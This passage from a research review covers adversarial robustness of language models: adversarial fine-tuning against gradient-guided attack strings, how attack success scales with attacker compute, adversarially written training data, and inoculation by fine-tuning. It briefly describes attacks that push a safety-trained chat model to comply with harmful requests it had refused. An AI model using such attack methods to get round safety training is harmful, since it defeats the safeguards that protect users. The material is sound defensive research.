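After clean fine-tuning, larger models were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, the gradient-guided attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. Clean accuracy could not have shown these patterns, because the smallest and largest Pythia models were 98% and 99% accurate on spam.

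Howe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to generate 200 new examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, with at most 800 from the pool and the rest clean. As the model became harder to fool, they made the attack stronger. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

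Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more computation overall, because each round required more. A large model that started out more robust than a small one kept its advantage without increasing it.

Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. The clean examples in each round probably helped, but the attacks also differ. An image attack alters the pixels that carry information about the class, so the network may have to give up features it needs on clean images. An added string leaves the original text intact, so a language model can learn to ignore the string and keep using the same features.

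### Attacks that the training left out

The models were next tested against attacks that differed from the training attack in strength, method or position.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided, at the end of the text | The same, with twice as many search steps | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| Gradient-guided, at the end | Weaker search without gradients, at the end | Protection carried over at all sizes |
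| Random strings, at the end | Gradient-guided, at the end | Success rate fell from over 95% to under 75% for small models; larger models gained less |
| Gradient-guided, at the end | Gradient-guided, 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Gradient-guided, at the end | Gradient-guided, at the start | No size was reliably protected |

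Adversarial training protected models from a weaker attack than the one used in training, but gave little protection from a stronger one. The same is true of images, where Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a large single-step attack had no resistance to PGD, and the DINO encoder above withstood the embedding attack but not the more damaging task attacks. Testing only with an attack weaker than the one used in training will therefore make the protection look more general than it is.

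The position of the string mattered even when the search method stayed the same. Models may have learned to give less weight to the end of the text rather than to recognise strings that don't belong. A larger model might learn the more general rule, which would explain why large models did better when the string moved slightly. But even they failed when it moved to the start. That test took a lot of compute, and Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed, so small differences between models on it mean little.

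The advantage of size also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model resisted the moved string on spam but not on the harder harmlessness task. Large networks also did best on average in the image benchmark, but the effect of size is harder to isolate there because they often had more pretraining data. With TRADES and 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, replacing ConvNeXt-T with the larger ConvNeXt-B raised average accuracy by 2.7 points when both had ordinary pretraining on ImageNet, and by 15.7 points when both had ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k.

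### When the attacker spends more

A stronger version of a familiar attack can also defeat a model that resisted the original. Howe and colleagues found that the attack success rate $\rho$ rises smoothly with the computation $\kappa$ that the attacker spends, roughly as

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the attack succeeds. If $a$ is 0.5, spending a hundred times as much multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%. A model that looks almost perfectly robust under a cheap attack may therefore be much less so under an expensive one, and a robust accuracy means little without the attacker's budget.

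Adversarial fine-tuning increases the computation an attack needs to succeed. For Pythia models classifying spam, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded half the time after clean fine-tuning. After adversarial fine-tuning that used ten times as much computation as one such attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial fine-tuning, to see which side gains when both use more. They plotted the attacker's computation against the defender's on logarithmic axes, and the slope was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the computation used for training increases the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. The slopes were even lower against a new attack or a string in a new position. But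 the slope reflects only how fast the two amounts grow, not that the defender trains the model once while the attacker has to repeat the computation for each text.

Larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it. They are extrapolating from classifiers with at most about 12 billion parameters, tested mainly on simple tasks such as spam detection. They also measured whether an attack could get Qwen2.5, which generates text, to comply with harmful requests it had refused. Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust, but the models tested had already had safety training, so size alone may not be the reason.

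Finding training examples with less compute might also help the defender. Searching for a harmful string is slow because tokens are discrete and a program has to try out replacements. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector of numbers, which an attack can adjust gradually, as PGD adjusts pixels. Howe and colleagues cite *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) as an example of this approach and suggest that it could change the slopes in the defender's favour. Real attackers can change only the text, so such training would have to protect against a kind of attack that it did not include.

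## Do language models generalise better when fine-tuned on adversarially written examples?

Adversarially written examples change the content of a text, unlike the strings that Howe and colleagues added, so they might teach a model not to rely on superficial patterns. For example, a passage might state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. A model can answer "Where was Marie Curie born?" by looking for a city next to the word "born". If the question is "Which city did she leave in 1891?", looking for a city next to "1891" gives Paris, but the correct answer is Warsaw. A model that trains on many such questions should learn not to use this shortcut.

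The most direct test is a randomised experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. Fine-tuning on adversarial questions usually improved accuracy on other adversarial test sets, but lowered it on a varied collection of other question sets. Three other studies had more favourable results, and the results differ largely because the studies used different test sets.

### How people write against a model

In question answering, a writer reads a short passage, types a question and highlights the answer in the passage. The model answers at once, and a program compares the two answers by their shared words:

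$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's words that are in the writer's answer, and $r$ is the share of the writer's words that are in the model's answer. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", $p$ is 2/3, $r$ is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.8. Both *Beat the AI* and Kaushik and colleagues counted the model as wrong only if $F_1$ was below 0.4, so the writer has not fooled the model here.

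A model also appears to fail when the writer's label is wrong, so other people have to check the examples. In *Adversarial NLI*, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.54% of examples, but other annotators confirmed a model error on only 9.52%, about half as many.

### A randomised comparison

Kaushik and colleagues had 741 people write questions about the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a model pretrained to spot words swapped in by another network), and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages for the same base pay, and the adversarial groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

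Randomly assigning writers to tasks makes the groups alike on average, so differences between their questions come from the task and its bonus. If writers chose their own task, those who chose to write adversarial questions might be better writers than those who didn't. Comparing new adversarial questions with an older ordinary dataset has a similar problem, because the writers, passages and instructions all differ.

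The researchers also matched the amount of data, passage by passage, because more training examples usually raise accuracy. Each writer produced five questions per passage. If three of the five fooled BERT, for example, the researchers put those three in the fooled set, three random questions from the same five in the random set, and three random ordinary questions about that passage in the ordinary set. For BERT, this gave three sets of about 11,300 training questions each.

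They then fine-tuned BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa ten times on each set. RoBERTa is a relative of BERT pretrained on more text. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, averaged from their results. The adversarial test sets are the three from *Beat the AI*. The other twelve test sets cover material such as biomedical articles, news, textbooks and trivia.

| Fine-tuned model and test sets | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Ordinary questions |
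|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 3 adversarial sets | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT, 12 other sets | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa, 3 adversarial sets | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa, 12 other sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA, 3 adversarial sets | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA, 12 other sets | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

On the adversarial test sets, questions that fooled BERT were better training data than ordinary questions in seven of nine comparisons, but only RoBERTa gained much on average. On the other twelve test sets, ordinary questions were better in 34 of 36 comparisons. Both exceptions were on DROP, which has many numerical and comparison questions that were also written to beat a model.

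BERT's loss of almost 10 points on the twelve sets probably overstates the harm of training on adversarial questions, because that training was unstable. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT's score had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the ten runs, compared with 0.4 after training on ordinary questions. RoBERTa's SQuAD scores were equally stable with both kinds of data, but it still lost an average of 5.9 points across the twelve sets.

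### Trying to fool a model and succeeding

All three models did better on both groups of test sets when trained on randomly chosen adversarial questions than when trained on those that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the question writers' attempts to fool a model explain these results better than whether they succeeded.

Wrong answer keys could also explain part of this difference. The researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked. A little over a quarter of the questions written against BERT fooled it, so if 5% of all the questions had a wrong answer key and BERT was marked wrong on each of them, they would make up about 18% of the questions that fooled it but only 5% of a random sample. The results in *Adversarial NLI* suggest that such noise harms training, since examples that annotators had confirmed were much more useful for training than the same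 number of unconfirmed ones.

Adding the adversarial questions to ordinary data didn't remove the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the twelve sets when Kaushik and colleagues trained it only on their original 23,100 questions. Adding the fooled questions lowered this to 42.2%, while adding random adversarial questions raised it to 47.0% and adding ordinary ones raised it to 47.7%. BERT gained from all three additions, but most from ordinary questions. (The ELECTRA figures for original plus fooled questions repeat BERT's almost exactly, which looks like a copying error.)

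RoBERTa scored between 72.6% and 73.0% on held-out questions from the original dataset with all three mixtures, so testing only on those questions would not have shown the loss.

### What the writers asked about

The adversarial writers changed the subject matter of the questions as well as removing shortcuts. The BERT validation sets have 1,130 questions each. In the ordinary set, 148 questions began with "when", 220 with "who" and 416 with "what". Among the questions that fooled BERT, the counts were 50, 159 and 587. In samples of 100, 7 ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 11 of those that fooled BERT and 18 of the random adversarial ones.

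Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at finding dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things. A model fine-tuned on their questions therefore gets fewer examples of question types that are common elsewhere. The questions written against BERT were also more often numerical, which may explain the gains on DROP, where RoBERTa scored 24.4% after fine-tuning on ordinary questions and 38.1% after fine-tuning on a random sample of adversarial ones. But questions written against ELECTRA were no more often numerical than ordinary ones, and RoBERTa still gained about 7 points on DROP from a random sample of them.

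Some writers found tricks that tested no useful skill. One asked for the largest number in the passage minus one, despite instructions not to ask about the passage's structure. To address this, the researchers propose giving writers an existing question to edit, which would also keep the mix of topics closer to normal.

### The strength of the model to beat

*Beat the AI* reported that models trained on adversarial questions generalise well to ordinary ones, but less well when the questions were written to fool a stronger model. The question writers tried to fool BiDAF (an older network without BERT's kind of pretraining), BERT or RoBERTa. On ordinary SQuAD questions, these three gave exactly the right answer 65.5%, 82.7% and 86.9% of the time, respectively.

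The table gives exact-match scores, first for BERT and then for RoBERTa, after fine-tuning on 10,000 questions of each kind. NaturalQuestions consists of real search queries, which were not written to fool a model.

| Training questions | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from SQuAD | 69.4 / 68.6 | 52.9 / 43.9 | 18.9 / 25.0 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 66.5 / 64.8 | 54.2 / 48.4 | 41.1 / 44.5 |
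| Written to beat BERT | 61.2 / 59.5 | 49.9 / 45.8 | 39.4 / 42.2 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 57.0 / 56.2 | 45.8 / 43.6 | 39.0 / 41.2 |

Fine-tuning on questions that BiDAF got wrong lowered SQuAD scores by 3 to 4 points but improved both models on NaturalQuestions. When the questions were ones that RoBERTa got wrong, SQuAD scores fell by over 12 points and neither model improved on NaturalQuestions. A strong model already answers most plain questions, so writers have to make their questions more unusual to find ones it gets wrong. Kaushik and colleagues collected questions using BERT and ELECTRA, which are much closer in strength to RoBERTa than to BiDAF, and this probably explains part of their less favourable result.

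*Beat the AI* compares adversarial and ordinary training sets that have the same passages and number of questions. The ordinary questions came from the existing SQuAD dataset, so different people wrote them and the comparison is not randomised. This gives ordinary training an advantage on SQuAD's own test questions, though not on NaturalQuestions.

When the researchers added the adversarial questions to all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, the loss on ordinary SQuAD questions disappeared, and RoBERTa's score on questions written to beat it rose from 16.1% to 34.7%. But most of the training data then resembled the ordinary SQuAD test. The training data also resembled the test on the original questions in the randomised study, and that test did not reveal a loss of more than 4 points elsewhere.

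Pretraining seems to affect whether a model can learn from adversarial questions. Training on the 10,000 questions that BiDAF got wrong, instead of on ordinary ones, raised BERT's score on new adversarial questions from 35.1% to 46.2%. The same change lowered BiDAF's score on those new questions from 7.1% to 5.3%, and its score on SQuAD from 40.9% to 11.5%. BERT's pretrained features are a likely reason for the difference, although the two networks also differ in architecture and size.

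### Replacing ordinary data with adversarial data

*Adversarial NLI* describes three rounds in which writers received a passage and a label, such as "definitely correct", and wrote a sentence to match. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had writers try to fool it.

Replacing part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data raised its accuracy on examples from the three rounds from 45.1%, 26.1% and 27.1% to 72.6%, 42.9% and 42.0%. On the two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, no score changed by more than half a point. The paper calls this an improvement on ordinary data too, but it is safer to read it as no loss. The remaining ordinary training data also came from SNLI and MNLI, so this test again resembles part of the training data.

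The researchers also ran stress tests, which target particular weaknesses and so bear more directly on whether a model relies on superficial patterns. Adding the adversarial data to RoBERTa's training raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. It made almost no difference on tests designed to mislead a model with negations or overlapping words. Of the examples that linguists analysed, 38% in the first round and 32% in the second involved numbers, so the model improved at something the writers had often asked about. The comparison didn't control for the amount of training data, so some of the gain may come from having more of it.

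The adversarial examples also contained superficial patterns of their own. The researchers trained a version of RoBERTa on only the sentence to be judged, without the passage it needed to do the task. When trained on all the data, this version scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, where guessing would score 33%. When trained without the adversarial data, it scored no better than guessing. RoBERTa with the passage, trained on all the data, scored only 48.9% and 44.4%.

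### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds may be too few for writers to cover a model's weaknesses. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) collected natural language inference examples over 20 rounds, which was feasible because it used only ten passages. Each round produced 550 examples by each of three methods: writing with no model, against a fixed model, and against a model retrained after every round. Different people wrote for each method, and at least three others checked every label.

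Wallace and colleagues tested the models on about 1,000 examples that experts had written about the same ten passages without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary examples gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but accuracy then levelled off, while adversarial examples kept improving it. After 20 rounds, training on examples written to fool the updated model gave 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary training, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary training. People scored 93.2%. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but they judged adversarial collection the better value.

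The number of rounds may matter mainly because it determines the amount of data per passage. Writers who faced the same model for all 20 rounds also produced better training data than writers with no model, so adversarial data can help without retraining the model. After 20 rounds, each passage had about 700 examples. The BERT sets in the randomised study had about three questions per passage, and its writers completed only one round. The two results are compatible, since adversarial data also did worse in the early rounds of the 20-round study.

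Some of the advantage was specific to RoBERTa, the model that the writers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned another pretrained model, ALBERT, on the same data, it reached 85.8% with examples written against the updated model and 83.1% with ordinary ones. The lead was 2.7 points, compared with more than 5 for RoBERTa.

Twenty rounds brought no measurable benefit beyond the ten passages. On MNLI and on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, all three methods gave about the same accuracy as the starting model, which had not been trained on the new examples. The adversarial data did contain fewer shortcuts, since a model given only the sentence to be judged scored 69.7% on it, compared with 75.4% on the ordinary data. But having fewer shortcuts in the data did not noticeably improve the model's accuracy on HANS, which is designed to expose one of them.

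### How much depends on the test set

*Beat the AI* and the randomised study share three test sources, so their results are directly comparable. The table gives the change in RoBERTa's exact-match score, in points, when questions that fooled BERT replace ordinary training questions.

| Test questions | *Beat the AI* | Kaushik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | +17.2 | +9.7 |
| SQuAD | −9.1 | −6.4 |
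| NaturalQuestions | +1.9 | −6.3 |

The two studies agree about DROP and SQuAD. They disagree about NaturalQuestions, but the 1.9-point gain is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the studies used different selections of its questions. Kaushik and colleagues tested on nine more sets, and RoBERTa did worse on all nine. Their conclusion looks less favourable largely because they tested on more kinds of ordinary questions.

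The choice of test set therefore explains more of the disagreement than the number of rounds or the strength of the model that writers tried to fool. Adversarial data helped most on other adversarial examples and, when there was enough of it, on new examples about the same passages. Writing against a weaker model reduced the loss on ordinary questions, and more rounds improved results on familiar passages, but neither consistently improved results on unfamiliar material.

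These results come from pretrained models from 2018 to 2020, each fine-tuned for a single task, and may not hold for current language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that Llama 2-chat 7B, a 2023 chat model, resisted new attacks better after fine-tuning on machine-written adversarial prompts, but this is again the kind of test on which adversarial data has usually helped.

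## What does it show when a few adversarial examples repair a failing model?

The studies of adversarially written questions fine-tuned models on thousands of examples to improve them. Researchers can also fine-tune on far fewer to find out why a model fails. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) starts from a challenge set, a collection of examples that expose a suspected weakness. Researchers usually build one by applying a fixed rule to ordinary examples, not by attacking a particular model.

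A model that does badly on a challenge set may lack the ability it needs, or its training data may never have required that ability. To tell these apart, Liu and colleagues train the model a little further on a small sample of the challenge set. They then retest it on other challenge examples and on the original test set. The sample plays the part of a vaccine, hence the name. (*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) concerns a different technique, which adds an instruction to the training data to prevent unwanted side effects of fine-tuning.)

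### Three outcomes

Suppose a model scores 80% on its original test and 50% on a challenge set, a gap of 30 points. If it scores 77% on the challenge set after fine-tuning on 100 challenge examples, it has closed 27 of the 30 points, or 90% of the gap. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Original test | Challenge set | What they infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked such cases |
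| The gap stays | Unchanged | Unchanged | The model cannot readily learn such cases |
| Original accuracy falls | Falls | Usually rises | The two datasets conflict, for example in their mix of labels or in their superficial patterns |

The researchers tried samples of up to 1,000 examples and several learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights. For each sample size, they reported the learning rate that gave the best challenge score. This favours closing the gap between the original and challenge scores, but it could also make the drop in the original test score look larger than necessary.

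### Stress tests and misleading sentences

Liu and colleagues applied the method to five of the stress tests for natural language inference and to Adversarial SQuAD. In each inference example, a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). They tested two inference models, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, and two question-answering models, BiDAF and QANet.

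| Challenge set | Change to the examples | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word | Neither model closed much of the gap |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Neither model closed much of the gap |
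| Numerical reasoning | Uses new sentence pairs about quantities | ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and decomposable attention with 750, but both lost much of their original accuracy |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap with 400 examples but lost about 7% of its original score; QANet followed the same trend |

The 100 examples amount to less than 0.03% of the original training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail on the word overlap and negation sets because of gaps in that data, not because they can't handle meaning. But each set adds the same phrase to every example, so a model can close the performance gap by learning to ignore that phrase. It might still fail on other sentences with overlapping words or negations.

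On length mismatch, ESIM started only 2.5 points below its original score, so it had little room to improve. The spelling result is stronger evidence of a weakness in the model, because a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better.

None of the four models had a self-supervised encoder. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) explains that inference models of this generation typically took only word vectors from pretraining. They used the labelled data to learn how to combine words, so their results provide little evidence about self-supervised features. Pretrained encoders may also start with smaller gaps. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) found BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet more robust than recurrent networks on stress tests for both tasks.

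### Three rules that solve the numerical test

ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues looked for an easier explanation and found that three rules classify 82% of the 7,596 numerical examples correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such examples.
2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664.
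3. Otherwise, answer "entailment", meaning that the hypothesis follows. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

None of the rules uses a number. The second rule also explains why accuracy on the original task might fall, since "more than" does not make an ordinary sentence neutral. Liu and colleagues conclude that if models master a dataset quickly but get worse at the original task, the dataset probably tests one narrow aspect of a skill.

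### RoBERTa and reasoning over tables

In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) applied the method to RoBERTa-large, a self-supervised encoder. Their task was natural language inference with a table as the premise. For example, a table that gives an album's release date as 29 March 1979 contradicts the statement that the album came out at the end of 1979.

One of the two challenge sets alters the statement, for instance by adding "not", and the other alters the table so that it no longer matches the real world. The second set detects models that answer from what they learned in pretraining. The results table below gives accuracy in per cent. Its last column covers only test examples where the alteration reversed the correct label.

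| Fine-tuning sample | Original test | Original test, new topics | Altered examples with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered statements | 74.88 | 64.94 | 51.48 |
| 100 altered statements | 67.44 | 58.51 | 57.91 |
| 300 altered statements | 67.24 | 58.62 | 57.49 |
| No altered tables | 74.88 | 64.94 | 44.01 |
| 100 altered tables | 69.72 | 59.66 | 50.40 |
| 300 altered tables | 67.34 | 57.58 | 52.09 |

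RoBERTa gained 6 to 8 points on the reversed examples and lost 5 to 8 on the original tests. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model relied on superficial patterns in both the original data and the challenge sets, and that the patterns in one don't hold in the other.

For the altered statements, the labels offer a simpler explanation. Gupta and colleagues made no neutral challenge examples, while about a third of the original test is neutral. After fine-tuning on 100 altered statements, accuracy fell by 7.44 points on the whole original test but by only 0.89 on a sample of it without neutral examples. If that sample is typical, accuracy on neutral examples must have fallen by about

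$$3 \times 7.44 - 2 \times 0.89 \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

RoBERTa may therefore mostly have learned to answer "neutral" less often. Liu and colleagues had warned that their test is uninformative when the challenge set has a lopsided mix of labels. The altered tables also lacked neutral examples, but the same calculation for them gives a fall of only about 4 points on neutral examples. Most of the loss in that case came from the other two labels, which fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation better.

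### Three ways to close a gap

When fine-tuning closes the gap between challenge-set and original accuracy without lowering the latter, the improvement has at least three possible explanations. The classifier may have started using a feature that the encoder already computed, the encoder may have learned a new feature, or the model may have found a shortcut that works only on that challenge set. Only the first would show that pretraining had supplied something useful.

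A second challenge set can expose a shortcut if it requires the same skill but lacks the first set's incidental patterns. Jia and Liang (2017) had already run such a check in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, which introduced Adversarial SQuAD. They retrained BiDAF from scratch on ordinary questions and on versions with a misleading sentence at the end of the passage, then tested it on a variant with the misleading sentence at the start and different fake answers. The scores are F1, the measure of shared words.

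| Test set | Ordinary training | With misleading sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Misleading sentence at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Misleading sentence at the start, other fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

BiDAF closed 87% of the performance gap on the kind of adversarial examples it was trained on, but only 12% on the variant. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Without the results on the variant, its reading comprehension would have seemed to improve.

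Rozen and colleagues ran the same kind of check on BERT, using templates to control how the test differed from the training sample. In their numerical examples, the label depends on the numbers, so the earlier shortcut doesn't work. For instance, "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" entails "more than 2 years" and contradicts "less than 5 years". With a random mix of numbers, BERT seemed to have mastered the task after 10,000 examples, although its accuracy on ordinary examples eventually fell by up to 6.5 points. But when they trained it on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. They suspect BERT had mostly memorised pairs of numbers.

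BERT did better on a grammatical skill, recognising that "lend us their air bases" means the same as "lend their air bases to us". After 4,000 examples, its accuracy on the contradictory cases rose from about 2% to 90%, and it did about as well with verbs missing from those examples. But it did its best on complex test sentences only when its training included complex sentences too. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tests negation in a similar way, limiting the fine-tuning examples so that a model can't pass by memorising the words in them.

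### Dormant or newly learned?

Passing a second test makes a shortcut less likely, but it doesn't show whether the feature was there before fine-tuning. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) gives a different prediction for each case. If BERT already represents sentence structure but has not connected it to the task, a few examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others. If the representation is missing, BERT should need many examples of each construction and improve little on the rest.

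They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and added up to 1,215 of the resulting pairs to nearly 300,000 ordinary training examples. They then tested the model on HANS, which two of them had earlier helped build from templates. HANS includes pairs such as "The lawyer saw the actor" and "The actor saw the lawyer", which contain the same words, although neither sentence follows from the other.

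| HANS examples where the hypothesis does not follow | Without swapped sentences | With 1,215 swapped sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap cases | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Prepositional phrases ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Adding about 400 swapped sentences to BERT's fine-tuning data raised its accuracy on relative clauses from 0.33 to 0.83 and left its accuracy on MNLI at 0.84. None of the added examples targeted relative clauses, which suggests that BERT already had usable features for sentence structure.

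The best model was about equally accurate on pairs where the hypothesis follows and pairs where it does not. This suggests that BERT did not just learn to answer "does not follow" whenever the words overlap, since it would then be right only on the second kind of pair. Its accuracy on the first kind did fall, however. Adding sentences with their words in random order brought no improvement, so the structure of the examples mattered.

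Passive sentences were an exception. Accuracy on them reached only 0.13 with the swapped sentences and 0.01 when the added examples were passive. Min and colleagues think pretraining may not have given BERT a strong enough representation of the passive. A single challenge set can therefore contain some failures caused by unused features and others caused by missing ones.

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) first tested whether models had the feature. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public base model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. In a control task, the models had to classify sentences by one feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Most passed, even with little pretraining.

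In the main task, a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the", predicted the training labels equally well. In the test sentences, the two features predicted different labels. Only the public model's answers matched the grammatical feature with any regularity. Warstadt and colleagues next replaced a small share of the training data with examples where only the grammatical feature predicted the right label.

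| Words in pretraining | Share of such examples at which the grammatical feature began to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is 10 examples. The models could represent the features long before they tended to use them, so much of the benefit of further pretraining was in strengthening that tendency. However, the control fine-tuned each model on thousands of sentences, so a model could have learned the feature then rather than during pretraining, though tests on sentences from other templates rule out simple memorising.

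The number of examples needed also depends on the training settings. Rozen and colleagues used a learning rate at least 14 times smaller than Warstadt and colleagues, which may be one reason BERT needed thousands of examples. The number of examples needed can be compared between encoders only under the same settings. A gap that remains after 1,000 examples may only mean that the sample was too small.

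### Choosing which examples to use

Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, asked whether the choice of examples matters. They trained a small ELECTRA model, which is a self-supervised encoder, on Adversarial SQuAD for five epochs and recorded how much its score on each question varied. Then they fine-tuned the original model on the 500 questions with the most variable scores, and compared the result with fine-tuning on 700 random questions and on 700 that had a misleading sentence. In one extra test, they shuffled the sentences of each passage so that the misleading one was no longer always last. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

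| Fine-tuning sample | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.54 | 63.63 | 61.55 | 42.35 |
| 700 random | 76.39 | 74.60 | 66.98 | 40.50 |
| 700 with misleading sentences | 75.53 | 75.43 | 68.27 | 38.17 |
| 500 most variable | 75.78 | 76.89 | 68.16 | 39.58 |

Chen and Tanrikulu's selection gave the largest gain on Adversarial SQuAD, which matches their report. They also report less damage elsewhere, but their selection lowered accuracy more than random selection did on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On the shuffled version, the gains from all three samples were only about half as large, so position probably accounted for part of the improvement.

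Even these gains may be overstated. Chen and Tanrikulu do not describe separating the fine-tuning questions from the 1,787 test questions, and the shuffled version reuses the same questions. If the 500 fine-tuning questions stayed in the test set, they made up 28% of it. Such an overlap could explain why the model was more accurate on Adversarial SQuAD than on ordinary SQuAD after fine-tuning. Selecting the fine-tuning questions also required answers to every question in the challenge set, so it did not save any labelling.

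### Larger and newer models

All of these inoculation results come from models released in 2020 or earlier. The closest recent evidence concerns fine-tuning in general. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared large pretrained models given the same information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, although fine-tuning did better in some cases than earlier work had suggested. Models also generalised better from fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data included inferences that a model had drawn from the prompt.

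A performance gap that remains after fine-tuning may reflect the limits of fine-tuning on a few examples, even if the model has the feature it needs. Putting the same examples in the prompt would be a useful check because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the model then also solved a second challenge set, it would have to be using abilities it already had.

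## How should such an evaluation be designed?

Several studies so far lack a comparison they needed. Chen and colleagues never adversarially trained the later layers on top of a standard encoder, Fan and colleagues had no standard encoder, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* had no network fine-tuned only on clean images. Adding a missing comparison later means training more networks under the same conditions, so researchers should choose the comparisons before they train anything.

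### A claim that could turn out false

The claim that self-supervised features are robust is too vague to test. A testable version might predict that, on photographs unlike those used in pretraining, a linear classifier trained on clean images will be at least 3 percentage points more accurate under attack with a self-supervised encoder than with a supervised one. It would also state that the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A difference of 1 percentage point would count against this prediction.

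In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without this threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can always succeed. They also recommend assuming the attacker knows how the whole system works. ZePAD's tests assumed a less informed attacker, so its scores support a narrower claim.

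### Cells and baselines

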